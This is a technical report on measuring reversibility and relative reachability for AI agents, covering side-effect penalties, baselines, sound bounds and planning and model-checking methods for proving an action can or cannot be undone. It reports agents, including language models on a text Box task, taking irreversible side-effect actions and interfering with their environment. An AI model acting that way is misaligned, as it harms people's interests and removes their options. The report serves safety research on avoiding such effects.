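# Estimating Reversibility and Reachability for Realistic AI Agents

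## What reversibility measures compute and what makes an estimate trustworthy

An action is reversible if it leaves open a way back to the earlier state of the world, or to a state that people have agreed to treat as equivalent. AI safety researchers took up reversibility because designers cannot list everything a machine should leave alone. For example, someone might tell a robot to cross a room but forget to mention the vase in its way. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) treats breaking the vase as a side effect, a disruption that the task did not require, unlike breaking eggs to make an omelette. A robot that keeps a way back open will usually avoid breaking the vase, even if its instructions don't mention it.

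To act on this idea, a program needs a number for how reliably or how quickly an agent could still reach a given state. A computer can calculate that number almost exactly in toy worlds, but has to estimate it for a robot arm or a language model with access to a company's files. Judging the estimate requires knowing which quantity it represents and which errors would do damage.

### States, policies and reachability

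The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives its standard form as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each step, and a starting state. A state must include everything that affects what happens next. On a board with an agent and one pushable box, the state consists of both positions, so it is different if the agent is in a new cell, even when the box is in its old one. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

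Most work in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, also applies discounting. A reward that lies n steps ahead counts γⁿ times as much as the same reward now, where γ is a number slightly below 1. Krakovna and colleagues use the same device to define the reachability of a state y from a state x:

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

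Here N_π(x;y) is the number of steps the policy π takes to get from x to y, infinite if it never arrives, and γ_r is the discount factor for reachability. The maximum is over all policies, including ones nobody has written or trained. With γ_r at 0.99, a state that the best policy always reaches in three steps has reachability 0.99³, or about 0.97. A state that it always reaches in a hundred steps has reachability of about 0.37, and a state that no policy can reach has 0.

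One can compute R by working backwards from the target. Every state reaches itself with value 1, and for any other x,

$$R(x;y) = \gamma_r \max_a \sum_{z} p(z \mid x,a)\, R(z;y)$$

In words: take the action whose possible next states z are, on average, best placed for reaching y, and discount by one step.

If γ_r equals 1, time drops out and only the chance of ever arriving remains:

$$R_1(x;y) = \max_\pi P\big(N_\pi(x;y) < \infty\big)$$

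Victoria Krakovna and colleagues prove that the discounted value approaches this probability as γ_r approaches 1. Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, discussed the difference between the two versions on the podcast AXRP after her host objected that one can mend a vase. The undiscounted version treats breaking a vase that the agent can mend as no loss, whereas the discounted version still counts the time the repair takes. Discounting therefore combines speed and certainty in one number. A value of about 0.9 may mean a sure return in ten steps or a quick return that fails one time in ten, and a safety rule with a threshold at 0.9 treats the two alike.

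### One lost state or many

The simplest safety measure built on reachability subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where s′ is a baseline state that serves for comparison, d measures how far the actual state has departed from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty against the task. Suppose for the moment that the baseline is the state in which the agent started. The unreachability penalty is then one minus the reachability of the baseline from the current state:

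$$d_{UR}(s_t;s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t;s'_t)$$

This penalty reaches its maximum after a single irreversible act, so it is 1 whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. If the task itself requires one irreversible step, the agent then has no further reason to hold back, which Krakovna (2018) calls a "what the hell effect" in *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of the research.

Leike and colleagues built a small board, now usually called the Box environment, that shows the flaw clearly. A box stands between the agent and its goal, and the agent can push the box but not pull it. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and every step costs 1. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can never get it out. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right, where it can still push the box back. A second score, hidden from the agent, deducts 10 points for a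 box in a corner and 5 for a box against a contiguous wall.

A reversibility penalty does not favour the longer route, because the agent cannot get back to the starting state on either route. After pushing the box to the right, the agent can return it to its old cell, but the agent then stands on the other side of the box, and the two can never both be back where they began. The penalty is therefore 1 on both routes, and the agent takes the short one.

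Relative reachability repairs this by looking at every state in the world:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

For each state s, the formula compares how reachable s is from the baseline with how reachable it is from the current state. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all |S| states, with gains counted as zero. Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases and four states: both vases intact, only the first intact, only the second intact, and both broken. From the baseline, where both are intact, the agent can reach all four states. After breaking one vase, it can reach only its current state and the state with both broken. It has lost access to two of the four states, so the undiscounted penalty is 1/2. The same formula gives a penalty of 3/4 for breaking both vases, whereas the unreachability penalty is 1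 in either case.

On the Box board, a push into the corner cuts off every state in which the box is anywhere else, while a push to the right cuts off fewer. Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple learning agent with each penalty and rescaled the hidden score so that the safe route counts as 1 and the corner route as 0. For every choice of baseline, unreachability scored 0, the same as no penalty, and relative reachability scored close to 1. These figures are averages over 20 runs. For each penalty, the experimenters tried eight values of β and kept the one with the best hidden score. This makes relative reachability look slightly better than it would in the field, where a designer would have no hidden score to tune against. It also strengthens the evidence against unreachability, which scored 0 even at its best setting.

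The result depends on counting the agent's own position as part of the state to be restored. If only the box's position counted, the push to the right would be reversible and even the plain penalty would separate the two routes. Krakovna grants on AXRP that one could call the result an artefact of this requirement, but thinks the board illustrates a real point, that irreversibility comes in degrees. A box against a wall has lost some of its freedom of movement, while a box in a corner has lost all of it. An appendix to the 2018 paper offers a softer version of reachability, which gives an agent partial credit for reaching states similar to the target, but somebody still has to choose how to measure similarity. Krakovna doubts that a measure of side effects can be useful without reflecting what people value, and the paper suggests that human feedback could be used to give more weight to the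 states that matter more.

Current language models also take the short route if nothing warns them. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, described the Box board in text to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash and told them to navigate efficiently. Gemini's median was 45 points of visible reward and 35 of hidden score, which is the corner route. Claude did only slightly better on the hidden score, at 38. Gallego then let the models revise their own written rules between attempts and gave them a one-bit warning after each dangerous step. Both models moved to the detour, with median visible and hidden scores of 43. However, the warnings came directly from the hidden score, so somebody had already worked out which pushes were irreversible, which is the hard part outside a toy world.

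### Compared with what?

The starting state is a good baseline only when the agent is the sole cause of change. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats, states that contain the dish can no longer be reached, and an agent that compares the current state with the starting state incurs a penalty for the loss. With that baseline, the relative reachability agent took the dish off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

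An inaction baseline avoids this problem. It compares the current state with the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing since the start, and in that state the customer also eats. But this baseline led to different odd behavior on a board where the agent earns 50 points for rescuing a vase from the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. With the discounted form of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected its points and put the vase back on the belt, because a broken vase brought the world closer to the baseline.

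The 2018 paper therefore favoured a stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state that would have followed if the agent had acted as it did up to the last step and then done nothing on that step. The agent is penalized for each change once, when it makes it, and has no remaining penalty to reduce afterwards. Because some effects are delayed, the method also needs inaction rollouts. A program simulates the agent doing nothing far into the future, from both the actual state and the baseline state, and compares the two futures.

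*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2020) withdrew the recommendation. In its counterexample, an agent must leave a house to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. One step later, the baseline includes the open door and therefore the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The paper returns to a baseline of inaction from the start of the episode. Krakovna now holds that a better task reward, which rewards the agent at every step the vase is intact, should prevent the trick with the rescued vase.

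The same paper gives a reason for averaging over states. Side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same environment, and each reachable state represents a possible future task. Plain reversibility is the special case where the only future task is returning to the start. In deterministic worlds, where each action has a single possible outcome, the future-task reward with an inaction baseline creates the same incentives as relative reachability. In random worlds the question is still open. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a customer walks in and eats the sushi. The agent should leave the dish alone whether or not the customer was going to come, but an average over the two cases doesn't represent either one.

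All versions assume that "doing nothing" is well defined. In a gridworld, it is an action that leaves the agent where it is. Krakovna and colleagues point out that for a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, and an agent compared against a crash can spill coffee all over the seats without penalty.

### What the exact calculation costs

The definitions take R for granted. To get it, the 2018 experiments kept a table with an entry for every ordered pair of states. At the outset the table listed each state as reachable only from itself. Whenever the agent moved from one state s_t to the next, the program went through every state x with a known route to s_t and every state y with a known route from s_{t+1}, and raised the entry for the pair if the new link gave a shorter way. In symbols, the update amounts to

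$$R(x;y) \leftarrow \max\big\{R(x;y),\; R(x;s_t)\cdot\gamma_r\cdot R(s_{t+1};y)\big\}$$

This works only if an action always has the same outcome in a given state. If the agent once gets through a gate that opens one time in a hundred, the table will record that route as reliable from then on. The experimenters also gave the program a perfect simulator of what happens when the agent does nothing, which both inaction baselines need. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes, gradually reducing random exploration to zero over the first 9,000 and using none in the last 1,000.

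On a small board, all of this takes little compute. Gallego gives the size of the Box board as 6 by 6. Even if every cell were open floor, an agent and a box could stand in only 36 × 35 = 1,260 arrangements, which makes about 1.6 million ordered pairs. A world completely described by 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a file exists or a switch is on, has 2²⁰ states, a little over a million, and about 1.1 trillion ordered pairs. At four bytes per entry, the table would fill 4.4 terabytes. Describing even one folder of documents well would take more than 20 facts, and 30 facts already give about 10¹⁸ pairs.

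Limited training experience is as much of a problem as limited memory. Leike and colleagues cap each episode at 100 steps, so 10,000 episodes give the agent at most a million steps, which is too few to visit each of the 2²⁰ (about 1.05 million) states once.

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact measure is not tractable beyond gridworlds. In her plain-language account, Krakovna adds that the agent does not know all the states when it starts to learn, and that the default outcome is hard to define and simulate. She proposes computing reachability for only some representative states. Attainable utility preservation, a related penalty, similarly uses a set of auxiliary goals instead of states. Any such shortcut gives up exact values, so it matters whether the estimate is too high or too low.

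### Which way an estimate may err

A reversibility estimator can make two kinds of mistakes. A false clearance marks an irreversible action as reversible, so the agent takes it and can't undo it. A false alarm marks a reversible action as irreversible, so the agent holds back or takes an unnecessary detour.

False alarms can make a safeguard fail. When Gallego added false warnings to at least one in ten harmless steps, Claude's hidden score on the Box board fell from 43 to 35, the score of the corner route. Claude learned from the warnings, and when enough of them were false, it no longer learned the right rule. Gallego conjectures that missed warnings would do even more harm, but did not test this.

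To control the direction of error one needs sound bounds. A sound lower bound L and a sound upper bound U satisfy

$$L(x;y) \le R(x;y) \le U(x;y)$$

for every pair in question, given stated assumptions about the world. This is a stronger property than accuracy. An estimator that is right on 99 percent of states may be wrong on the one state where the agent is about to delete a database, and its average error gives no hint of that.

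To show that a change can be undone, an estimate needs a lower bound establishing that the old state's reachability from the new one is high, while showing that a disaster cannot be reached from the current state requires an upper bound establishing that its reachability is low or zero. The upper bound is harder to establish because it must cover every possible policy, including those nobody has thought of. A single plan that demonstrably works is enough for a lower bound, since the best policy does at least as well.

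Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, a collection of simulated robot tasks, provide a good illustration. To label a state, their program saves the complete state of the physics simulator, looks for a way back to the task's usual starting conditions with routines made for each kind of task, and then restores the saved state. If it finds a way back, the simulated state was recoverable and the matter is closed. If it finds none, a better search might still have succeeded. Of the 44.9 million transitions in their data, 28.3 percent carry the irreversible label. Where that label rests on a failed search, the true share may be smaller but not larger, which makes the labelled share an upper bound on irreversibility. (The paper describes it as a lower bound, but the logic of the procedure runs the other way.)

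A lower bound on the probability of return can show that a policy is safe even when the exact value is too hard to compute. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) considered an agent that has only a probability distribution over the possible dynamics of its world. They call its exploration safe at level δ if a return policy brings the agent home with probability at least δ whenever someone recalls it. Deciding whether any such exploration policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known for all cases. They therefore replaced the unknown dynamics with their average and subtracted a correction that grows with the uncertainty about each transition. They prove that the result never exceeds the true probability of return, so a policy that meets level δ on this stricter test is safe at that level, provided that the agent's beliefs about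 the dynamics are sound. The test also rejects some exploration that would have been safe. The guarantee depends on the correction, and the paper gives a small example of a policy that is safe under the average dynamics but unsafe under the real uncertainty.

For the unreachability penalty, a lower bound is all that a cautious designer needs. The penalty is 1 − R(s_t;s′_t), so putting L in place of R can only make it larger, and no loss goes unpunished. Relative reachability is more demanding, because it contains a difference. Each term in the sum,

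$$\max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\,0\big),$$

rises with reachability from the baseline state and falls with reachability from the current state. To be sure of not understating it, one has to overstate the first quantity and understate the second:

$$\max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\,0\big) \;\le\; \max\big(U(s'_t;s) - L(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

So a cautious penalty needs an upper bound from the baseline and a lower bound from the current state. Swapping these bounds gives the lenient term, max(L(s′_t;s) − U(s_t;s), 0), which is a lower bound on the true term. Averaged over all states, the cautious and lenient penalties differ by at most the average gap between U and L at the baseline plus the average gap at the current state, so loose bounds at either one can leave a large difference between the penalties.

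A loss estimate computed from two lower bounds on reachability can be too low or too high. Suppose the agent could have reached s from the baseline but cannot reach it from the current state, so the true loss is 1. If the estimator has not found the route from the baseline, it assigns 0 to both reachabilities and the estimated loss is 0. Now suppose s is reachable from both states, so the true loss is 0. If the estimator has found only the route from the baseline, the estimated loss is 1. In both cases, the reachability estimates are valid lower bounds.

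The table in the 2018 experiments works this way. Its entries start at 0 and rise only when the agent finds a route, so in a deterministic world they are lower bounds, and the program subtracts one lower bound from another. Permanently locking the door to a room that the agent has never entered adds no penalty, because the room counts as unreachable before and after. This probably did no harm on the Box board, since thousands of episodes were enough to find nearly every route. In a world too large to explore, the penalty would be least sensitive to losing the options that the agent knows least about.

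The upper bound on reachability from the baseline has to be reasonably tight as well as sound, because an overly cautious estimate can make the agent behave worse. Setting the bound to 1 everywhere is sound, but it removes the baseline's influence. The penalty becomes one minus the average lower bound on reachability from the current state, and the agent can reduce it only by keeping as many states as possible provably reachable, including states that would have been lost anyway. This is in effect the future-task reward without a baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues showed in 2020 creates an incentive to interfere, for example by taking sushi from the customer.

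### Who does the restoring

The maximum over policies in the definition of R is also ambiguous about whose policies count. Suppose an agent deletes a file that is backed up on a server. A person with the right password and an hour to spare could restore it. The company's undo script might fail because it looks only in the recycle bin, and the agent itself will not restore the file because it has no reason to. The file "can be restored" if we count what the person could do, but not if we count only what the script or the agent would do.

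R measures reversibility under the best possible policy. We can also fix a policy π and measure the probability that π gets back, which is at most the undiscounted R₁. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) defines reversibility both ways, as the highest value that any policy achieves and as the value under the agent's own fixed policy. The paper's estimate is only an upper bound on reversibility, so a low estimate can show that an action is irreversible, but a high estimate doesn't show that it is reversible.

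Reversibility can also be measured using an available recovery policy, a middle ground between using an ideal policy and using the agent's usual behavior. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train a recovery policy alongside the main agent and let it veto actions from which it would probably fail to return. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether another policy could have succeeded. Their program labels a state irreversible after a set number of failed attempts, a rule that catches every truly irreversible state but also flags some recoverable ones.

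*Learning to Undo* (2025) estimates reversibility from the agent's own behaviour. Its method notes each state and action, waits K steps, records whether the agent has returned to the state, and keeps a running average. If the agent's behaviour is stable and it visits the state often enough, the average approaches the probability that this agent returns within K steps. If an agent walks down a corridor and has no reason to turn back, every step will look irreversible, even if it could turn back.

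Experiments show that a trained agent can fail almost every time at a task where the best policy would succeed. In one task from Shaik and Venkataraman, a region of the floor pulls the agent inwards with more force than its motors can exert. An agent that enters fast enough can cross the region, so the goal stays within reach however large the region is. At the largest size, agents trained with three methods that learn without environment resets, including Leave no Trace, ended up trapped in nearly every trial. The agent trained with MoReFree, which plans with a learned model of the world, eventually settled on a fast crossing and was never trapped. A correct estimate of R from the starting state would have been high throughout, so it would not have predicted the other three agents' failures.

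Uncertainty can create the same gap even for an agent that plans perfectly. Moldovan and Abbeel describe two equally likely worlds in which the way home leads through different states, and the agent does not know which world it is in. A return policy exists in each world, but if a wrong turn is final, any single plan the agent commits to works only half the time. Their definition of safety therefore requires one return policy that works across the agent's whole range of beliefs. They also show that an action cannot always be classed as safe or unsafe on its own. In another example, the same first move begins both a policy that is safe at level 0.8 and a policy that is certain to end in a trap.

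Which reading a safety claim should use depends on what it asserts. For recovery, the best policy is the most generous standard. A proof that some policy could restore the file is of little use if nobody has that policy, so a tested recovery routine is worth more. The best policy is the strictest standard for disasters, because if no policy can reach the disaster, neither this agent nor a retrained version of it can. It is usually easier to show that the current agent will not cause the disaster, but that finding stops applying as soon as someone changes the agent.

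## Symbolic search and abstraction in large state spaces

In a deterministic world, the undiscounted reachability R₁(x;y) is 1 if some sequence of actions leads from state x to state y, and 0 otherwise. A program can determine which by searching a graph whose nodes are states and whose edges are actions. The same search is useful in a random world if the graph has an edge for every outcome with nonzero probability. R₁(x;y) is then above 0 if the graph contains a path from x to y, and exactly 0 if it doesn't. Estimating how far R₁ is above 0 requires probability bounds, but the absence of a path back is enough to prove that an action is irreversible under any policy.

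### How hard the question is

Searching a state graph is easy if the graph is written out in full, because a breadth-first search follows each arrow at most once. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) explains that even the exact best probability of reaching a target can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the MDP. But the graph can be too large to write out. A world with 300 yes-or-no facts has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

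Planning programs therefore work from compact descriptions. In STRIPS, a planning language from 1971, a state is the set of facts that are currently true. An action a has three lists: the facts that must hold beforehand, pre(a), the facts it makes true, add(a), and the facts it makes false, del(a). Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, write the result of applying a in state s as

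$$a[s] = (s \setminus del(a)) \cup add(a)$$

A page of such actions can describe an enormous graph, so the same question becomes much harder relative to the length of its description. Deciding whether a STRIPS task has a plan is PSPACE-complete, which means it can be done with memory polynomial in the length of the description but is as hard as any other problem solvable within that limit. No known algorithm is fast in every case. If plans are limited to polynomial length, the problem is NP-complete, so a proposed plan can be checked quickly but finding one may be slow.

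In general, deciding whether an action can be undone is PSPACE-hard, as planning is. *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) shows this by turning any planning task into a question about reversal. The proof adds a "start" action that leads from a special state to the task's initial state, and an "end" action that leads from any goal state to the special state. The agent can undo "start" exactly when the original task has a plan.

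Eiter, Erdem and Faber point out in *On Reversing Actions* that when reversing an action, the state to return to is generally unknown, because the same action can occur in many states. A planner can look for a separate undo plan for each of those states or for one plan that works in all of them. Planning researchers call an action universally uniformly reversible if a single plan always undoes it. For example, unloading a parcel always undoes loading it.

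Deciding whether such a plan of polynomial length exists is only NP-complete, because the plan can't change or depend on any fact outside the action's precondition. If it changed some other fact f, two starting states that differ only in f would end up with the same value of f, so the plan would fail to restore one of them. If it needed f to be true, it would fail wherever f is false. A program can therefore ignore all facts outside the precondition and test a proposed plan from a single starting state. This single test is no longer enough if the plan has to work only in states that satisfy a given formula, and the known upper bound rises to Σ₂ᴾ, one level above NP.

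Deciding whether an action is reversible is even harder when actions are described by templates such as "move X from Y to Z", which Morak, Chrpa and colleagues study in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*. The general question is undecidable for templates because the formula that specifies the relevant states can be any sentence of first-order logic. It is EXPSPACE-complete if the list of objects is fixed, but finding one universal undo plan of polynomial length remains NP-complete.

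*Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes weak from strong reversibility for actions with several possible outcomes. An action is weakly reversible if, after every outcome, there is a way back that may succeed. It is strongly reversible if some policy is certain to get back, assuming that repeating an action eventually produces each of its possible outcomes. In this report's notation, R₁ is above 0 in the weak case and equal to 1 in the strong case. Deciding weak reversibility is PSPACE-complete, and deciding strong reversibility is EXPTIME-complete. Neither result depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the logic problem 3-SAT that OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026, as The New York Times (2026) reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*.

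A planning task with the right structure can be much easier than the worst case. *The Role of Macros in Tractable Planning* (2014) presents a planner for a class of tasks with reversible variables. The planner runs in polynomial time if certain groups of variables stay below a fixed size, even though the plans may be exponentially long. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle belongs to this class. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, but a planner can store each repeated sequence of moves once, as a macro, and refer back to it.

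### Searching whole sets of states

Breadth-first search collects the states one action away from the start, then those two actions away, and so on. Early model checkers kept these states in a list or table. *Symbolic Model Checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992) observes that such a list or table grows in proportion to the number of states, and instead stores a set of states as a formula.

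If n bits describe each state, a set of states can be represented as a function that returns 1 for its members and 0 for everything else. A binary decision diagram, or BDD, is a flow chart for such a function. Each node tests one bit, with one exit for 0 and one for 1. Every route tests the bits in the same order, and the program merges nodes that start identical subcharts. For a given order, each set has exactly one fully merged diagram, so checking whether two sets are equal is easy.

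A second diagram, T(s,s′), represents the actions by returning 1 if some action leads from s to s′. To test whether an action is reversible, the program starts with a set X₀ that contains only the state just after the action. It then repeats the step

$$X_{i+1}(s') = X_i(s') \,\lor\, \exists s\,[\,X_i(s) \land T(s,s')\,]$$

which adds every state that one further action can reach. If the old state turns up in the set, the program traces a return path by picking a predecessor from each earlier round. If a round adds nothing and the old state is still missing, no return path exists. The method can therefore give either a path or a proof that there is none.

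Burch and colleagues used this approach on models with more than 10²⁰ states. They illustrated it with a simple pipelined circuit, whose regular structure kept the diagrams small. A diagram's size depends on the pattern in the set it represents and hardly at all on how many members the set has. The set of all 100-bit states with an even number of 1s has about 6 × 10²⁹ members, but its diagram needs only 199 nodes.

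The order of the bits can matter just as much. For example, a diagram of the states in which a 30-bit backup is identical to a 30-bit original needs 90 nodes if it tests the first bit of each, then the second bit of each, and so on. If it tests the whole original before the backup, it needs more than a billion nodes, because it has to distinguish every possible value of the original at the halfway point. For some functions, including the middle digits of a product of two binary numbers, every order leads to an exponentially large diagram.

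Where the diagrams stay small, they also give a way to calculate relative reachability without the table of state pairs. In a deterministic world with γ_r equal to 1, a state adds to the penalty only if the agent could have reached it from the baseline and cannot reach it now. The penalty is therefore

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{|\,\mathrm{Reach}(s'_t)\setminus \mathrm{Reach}(s_t)\,|}{|S|}$$

where Reach(x) is the set of states reachable from x. Two searches produce the two sets, and a single pass through a diagram counts its members. In the example with two vases, breaking one shrinks the reachable set from four states to two, and the formula gives 1/2 as before. Because the search works from a model of the actions and not from the agent's experience, locking a room that the agent has never entered would add to the penalty, whereas the table in the 2018 experiments would have missed the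 loss.

### Searching one path length at a time

Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, avoided the growth of the diagrams by handing the problem to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. Their method is bounded model checking. For a chosen number of steps k, the program writes one formula with k + 1 copies of the state:

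$$s_0 = x \;\land\; T(s_0,s_1) \land T(s_1,s_2) \land \dots \land T(s_{k-1},s_k) \;\land\; s_k = y$$

If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, those values describe a path from x to y. If it proves that no such values exist, there is no path of exactly k steps, and the program tries k + 1.

Faber and colleagues tested this kind of search using answer set programming, a relative of SAT solving, and an extension of it. In their artificial test worlds, one action switches off n facts at once, and the only way to undo it is to switch them back on one by one in a fixed order, which takes n steps. Within a 20-minute limit, even the slower of two simple encodings found the undo plan and ruled out any other for up to 150 facts. Both proved that no plan of n − 1 steps exists for up to 250 facts. These results are easy to misread because the simple encodings handle so many facts by looking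 only at those in the action's precondition. One of the general encodings, which check a plan against every starting state, ran out of time at seven facts.

The answer for n − 1 steps is correct, but the action is still reversible. A user who takes "no path within k steps" to mean "irreversible" will raise a false alarm whenever the shortest way back is longer than k steps. The bounded answer proves irreversibility only if k exceeds the length of the longest route that might be needed, which can be close to the number of states. In the Tower of Hanoi with 30 discs, the shortest route between two states can take more than a billion moves.

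For the discounted measure, however, a bounded answer may be enough. If no path of k steps or fewer exists, no policy can arrive before step k + 1, so

$$R(x;y) \le \gamma_r^{\,k+1}$$

In a deterministic world, finding a path of k steps shows that reachability is at least γ_r^k. In a random world, the path may succeed only some of the time, so this lower bound must be multiplied by the probability that it does. If γ_r is 0.99, ruling out all paths of up to 300 steps shows that reachability is below 0.05.

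### Proving that there is no way back

IC3, also known as property-directed reachability or PDR, uses a SAT solver too, but it can find a proof without writing out long paths. It keeps a sequence of sets F₀, F₁, …, F_k, where F₀ contains only the starting state. Each later F_i contains every state reachable within i steps, and possibly others, but never the target.

The solver checks whether any state in F_k is one action away from the target. If it finds such a state, z, it then checks whether any state in F_{k−1} is one action away from z. If none is, z can't be reached within k steps. The program then looks for a small part of z's description that is enough to rule z out, and deletes every state that shares this part from the sets, so one check can eliminate an enormous number of states. If some state in F_{k−1} does lead to z, the program repeats the check from that state, one set earlier.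 If the chain of states reaches back to F₀, it is a real return path.

Once no state in F_k leads to the target, the program adds another set and carries over the restrictions that still hold. It stops when two neighbouring sets are equal. That set contains the starting state but not the target, and no action leads out of it, so no sequence of actions can reach the target. Logicians call such a set an inductive invariant.

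For a box in a corner, "the box is in this corner" is a short invariant. To push the box out, the agent would have to stand inside a wall, so no action changes the box's position. The proof is still one line long if the world contains a thousand other rooms, whereas a search that lists states would have to go through every arrangement of those rooms. IC3 works best when the reason for irreversibility is local like this. It may take very long if the only invariants involve most of the facts at once.

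*Adapting h++ for Proving Plan Non-Existence* describes Reachlunch, a planner that recognises tasks with no solution. It first runs a blind depth-first search. If that does not settle the task, it translates the task into logic and passes it to a PDR program built on the SAT solver Minisat. To test whether an action is reversible with such a planner, one would use the state after the action as the start and the state before it as the goal.

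### Leaving out orders that make no difference

Suppose an agent has created ten files in ten folders and needs to delete them. It can do so in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, which together pass through 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of deleted and remaining files. Every order ends in the same state, so a search could explore only one order, which passes through 11 states.

Partial-order reduction cuts down the search by limiting which actions the program tries in each state. Two actions are independent if neither enables or prevents the other and both orders have the same result; otherwise, they interfere. In each state, the program picks a condition that the target requires but that doesn't hold yet, and collects every action that could bring it about. For each collected action that isn't possible yet, it picks one missing precondition and adds every action that could supply it. For each collected action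 that is possible, it adds every action that interferes with it. When there is nothing left to add, the program tries only the collected actions that are possible now.

If a path to the target exists, one can swap neighbouring independent steps until the path begins with one of these actions. So the reduced search finds a way back if there is one, and running out of states proves that there is none. Unlike the symbolic methods, it can store states one at a time. It doesn't reduce the number of states when all actions interfere, which a small detail can cause. For example, if each deletion adds a line to a shared log that is part of the state, different orders lead to different states, and the search must again cover millions of cases.

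### Merging states

The methods so far keep every distinction in the model. An abstraction drops some of them by merging states into groups and searching the graph of groups. To know what a path in this smaller graph means, one has to say when an arrow leads from group A to group B. Two rules are in use:

- A may arrow requires that at least one state in A has a step into B.
- A must arrow requires that every state in A has a step into B.

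Every real path has a matching path of may transitions, so if no may path exists, no real path does either. A path of must transitions shows that every state in the first group can reach some state in the last group. This proves an exact return only if the last group contains just the original state or states accepted as equivalent to it.

A box-pushing example shows what can go wrong. A room is five cells wide, and the cells along its top wall are numbered 1 to 5, so cells 1 and 5 are corners. The box starts in cell 3, and only its position has to be restored. In each step, the agent walks into position and pushes the box once. If it pushes the box to cell 4, it can walk round to cell 5 and push the box back. If it pushes the box on to cell 5, the box is stuck in the corner.

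Suppose an abstraction merges "box against the wall in cell 4" and "box in the corner" into one group, "box at the edge". There is a may arrow from this group to cell 3, because the return works from cell 4. An estimator that accepts may paths as undo plans will therefore clear the push into the corner, which is a false clearance. There is no must arrow, because the return fails from the corner (cell 5). An estimator that requires must paths will therefore not clear the push into cell 4, which is a false alarm. If the group is split in two, both rules give the right answer for both cells.

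Counterexample-guided refinement finds such splits automatically. The program starts with a few large groups and looks for a may path back to the old state. If there is none, this proves that there is no return, and the program stops. Otherwise, it replays the path in the full model, from the actual state. If the replay succeeds, the path is a real undo plan. If it fails, the program splits the group where it failed, separating the states that the replay reached from those that allow the next step, and searches again. With the box in the corner, the first replay fails at the push towards cell 3. The program separates cell 5 from cell 4, finds no arrow from cell 5 to cell 3, and reports that there is no return. In a finite world this process always ends, but in the worst case it must first split the groups into single states. A few yes-or-no predicates can also define the groups, an approach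 that some researchers apply to the recorded behaviour of trained agents.

*Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, 2021) studies an obvious first abstraction for reversibility, which keeps only the variables in the action's precondition. If a truck drives from A to B on a one-way road in a world that also contains parcels, the abstraction keeps the truck's location and drops the parcels. If there is no route from B to A, the drive is irreversible in every state. If the truck can return via C, driving from B to C and then from C to A is an undo plan that always works, because neither drive involves a dropped variable. If the only abstract path back uses actions that also depend on dropped variables, the path might be real in some states and not in others, and the abstraction alone isn't enough to determine which.

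*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) reports tests based on the same restriction for 1,871 actions from 20 benchmark worlds with uncertain outcomes. The tests certified 900 actions as at least weakly reversible and 158 as irreversible, and left 813 undecided. In the blocks world, 185 of 190 actions remained undecided, mainly because their effects involve variables that their preconditions don't mention. No run reached the time limit, so faster computers would not have helped. Deciding the remaining actions requires either a finer abstraction or asking about the current state instead of all states at once.

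Coarse abstractions are better at proving that no way back exists. In *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*, Daum, Torralba and colleagues used a planner to search for undo plans that can branch on facts observed along the way. For most tests, they required only that every fact that was true before the action become true again. Of the planner's proofs that no such plan exists, 52 percent came from its preprocessing, 47 percent from its first rough estimate, and only 1 percent from an actual search. The preprocessing and the estimate both ignore that actions can make facts false, a simplification that can add paths but never removes one. The cases that the planner settled had on average 93 relevant facts that the action did not touch, and up to 485.

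*Fast Detection of Unsolvable Planning Instances Using Local Consistency* has a similar trade-off, controlled by an adjustable parameter. Raising the parameter lets the program recognise more tasks as unsolvable, but each test takes longer.

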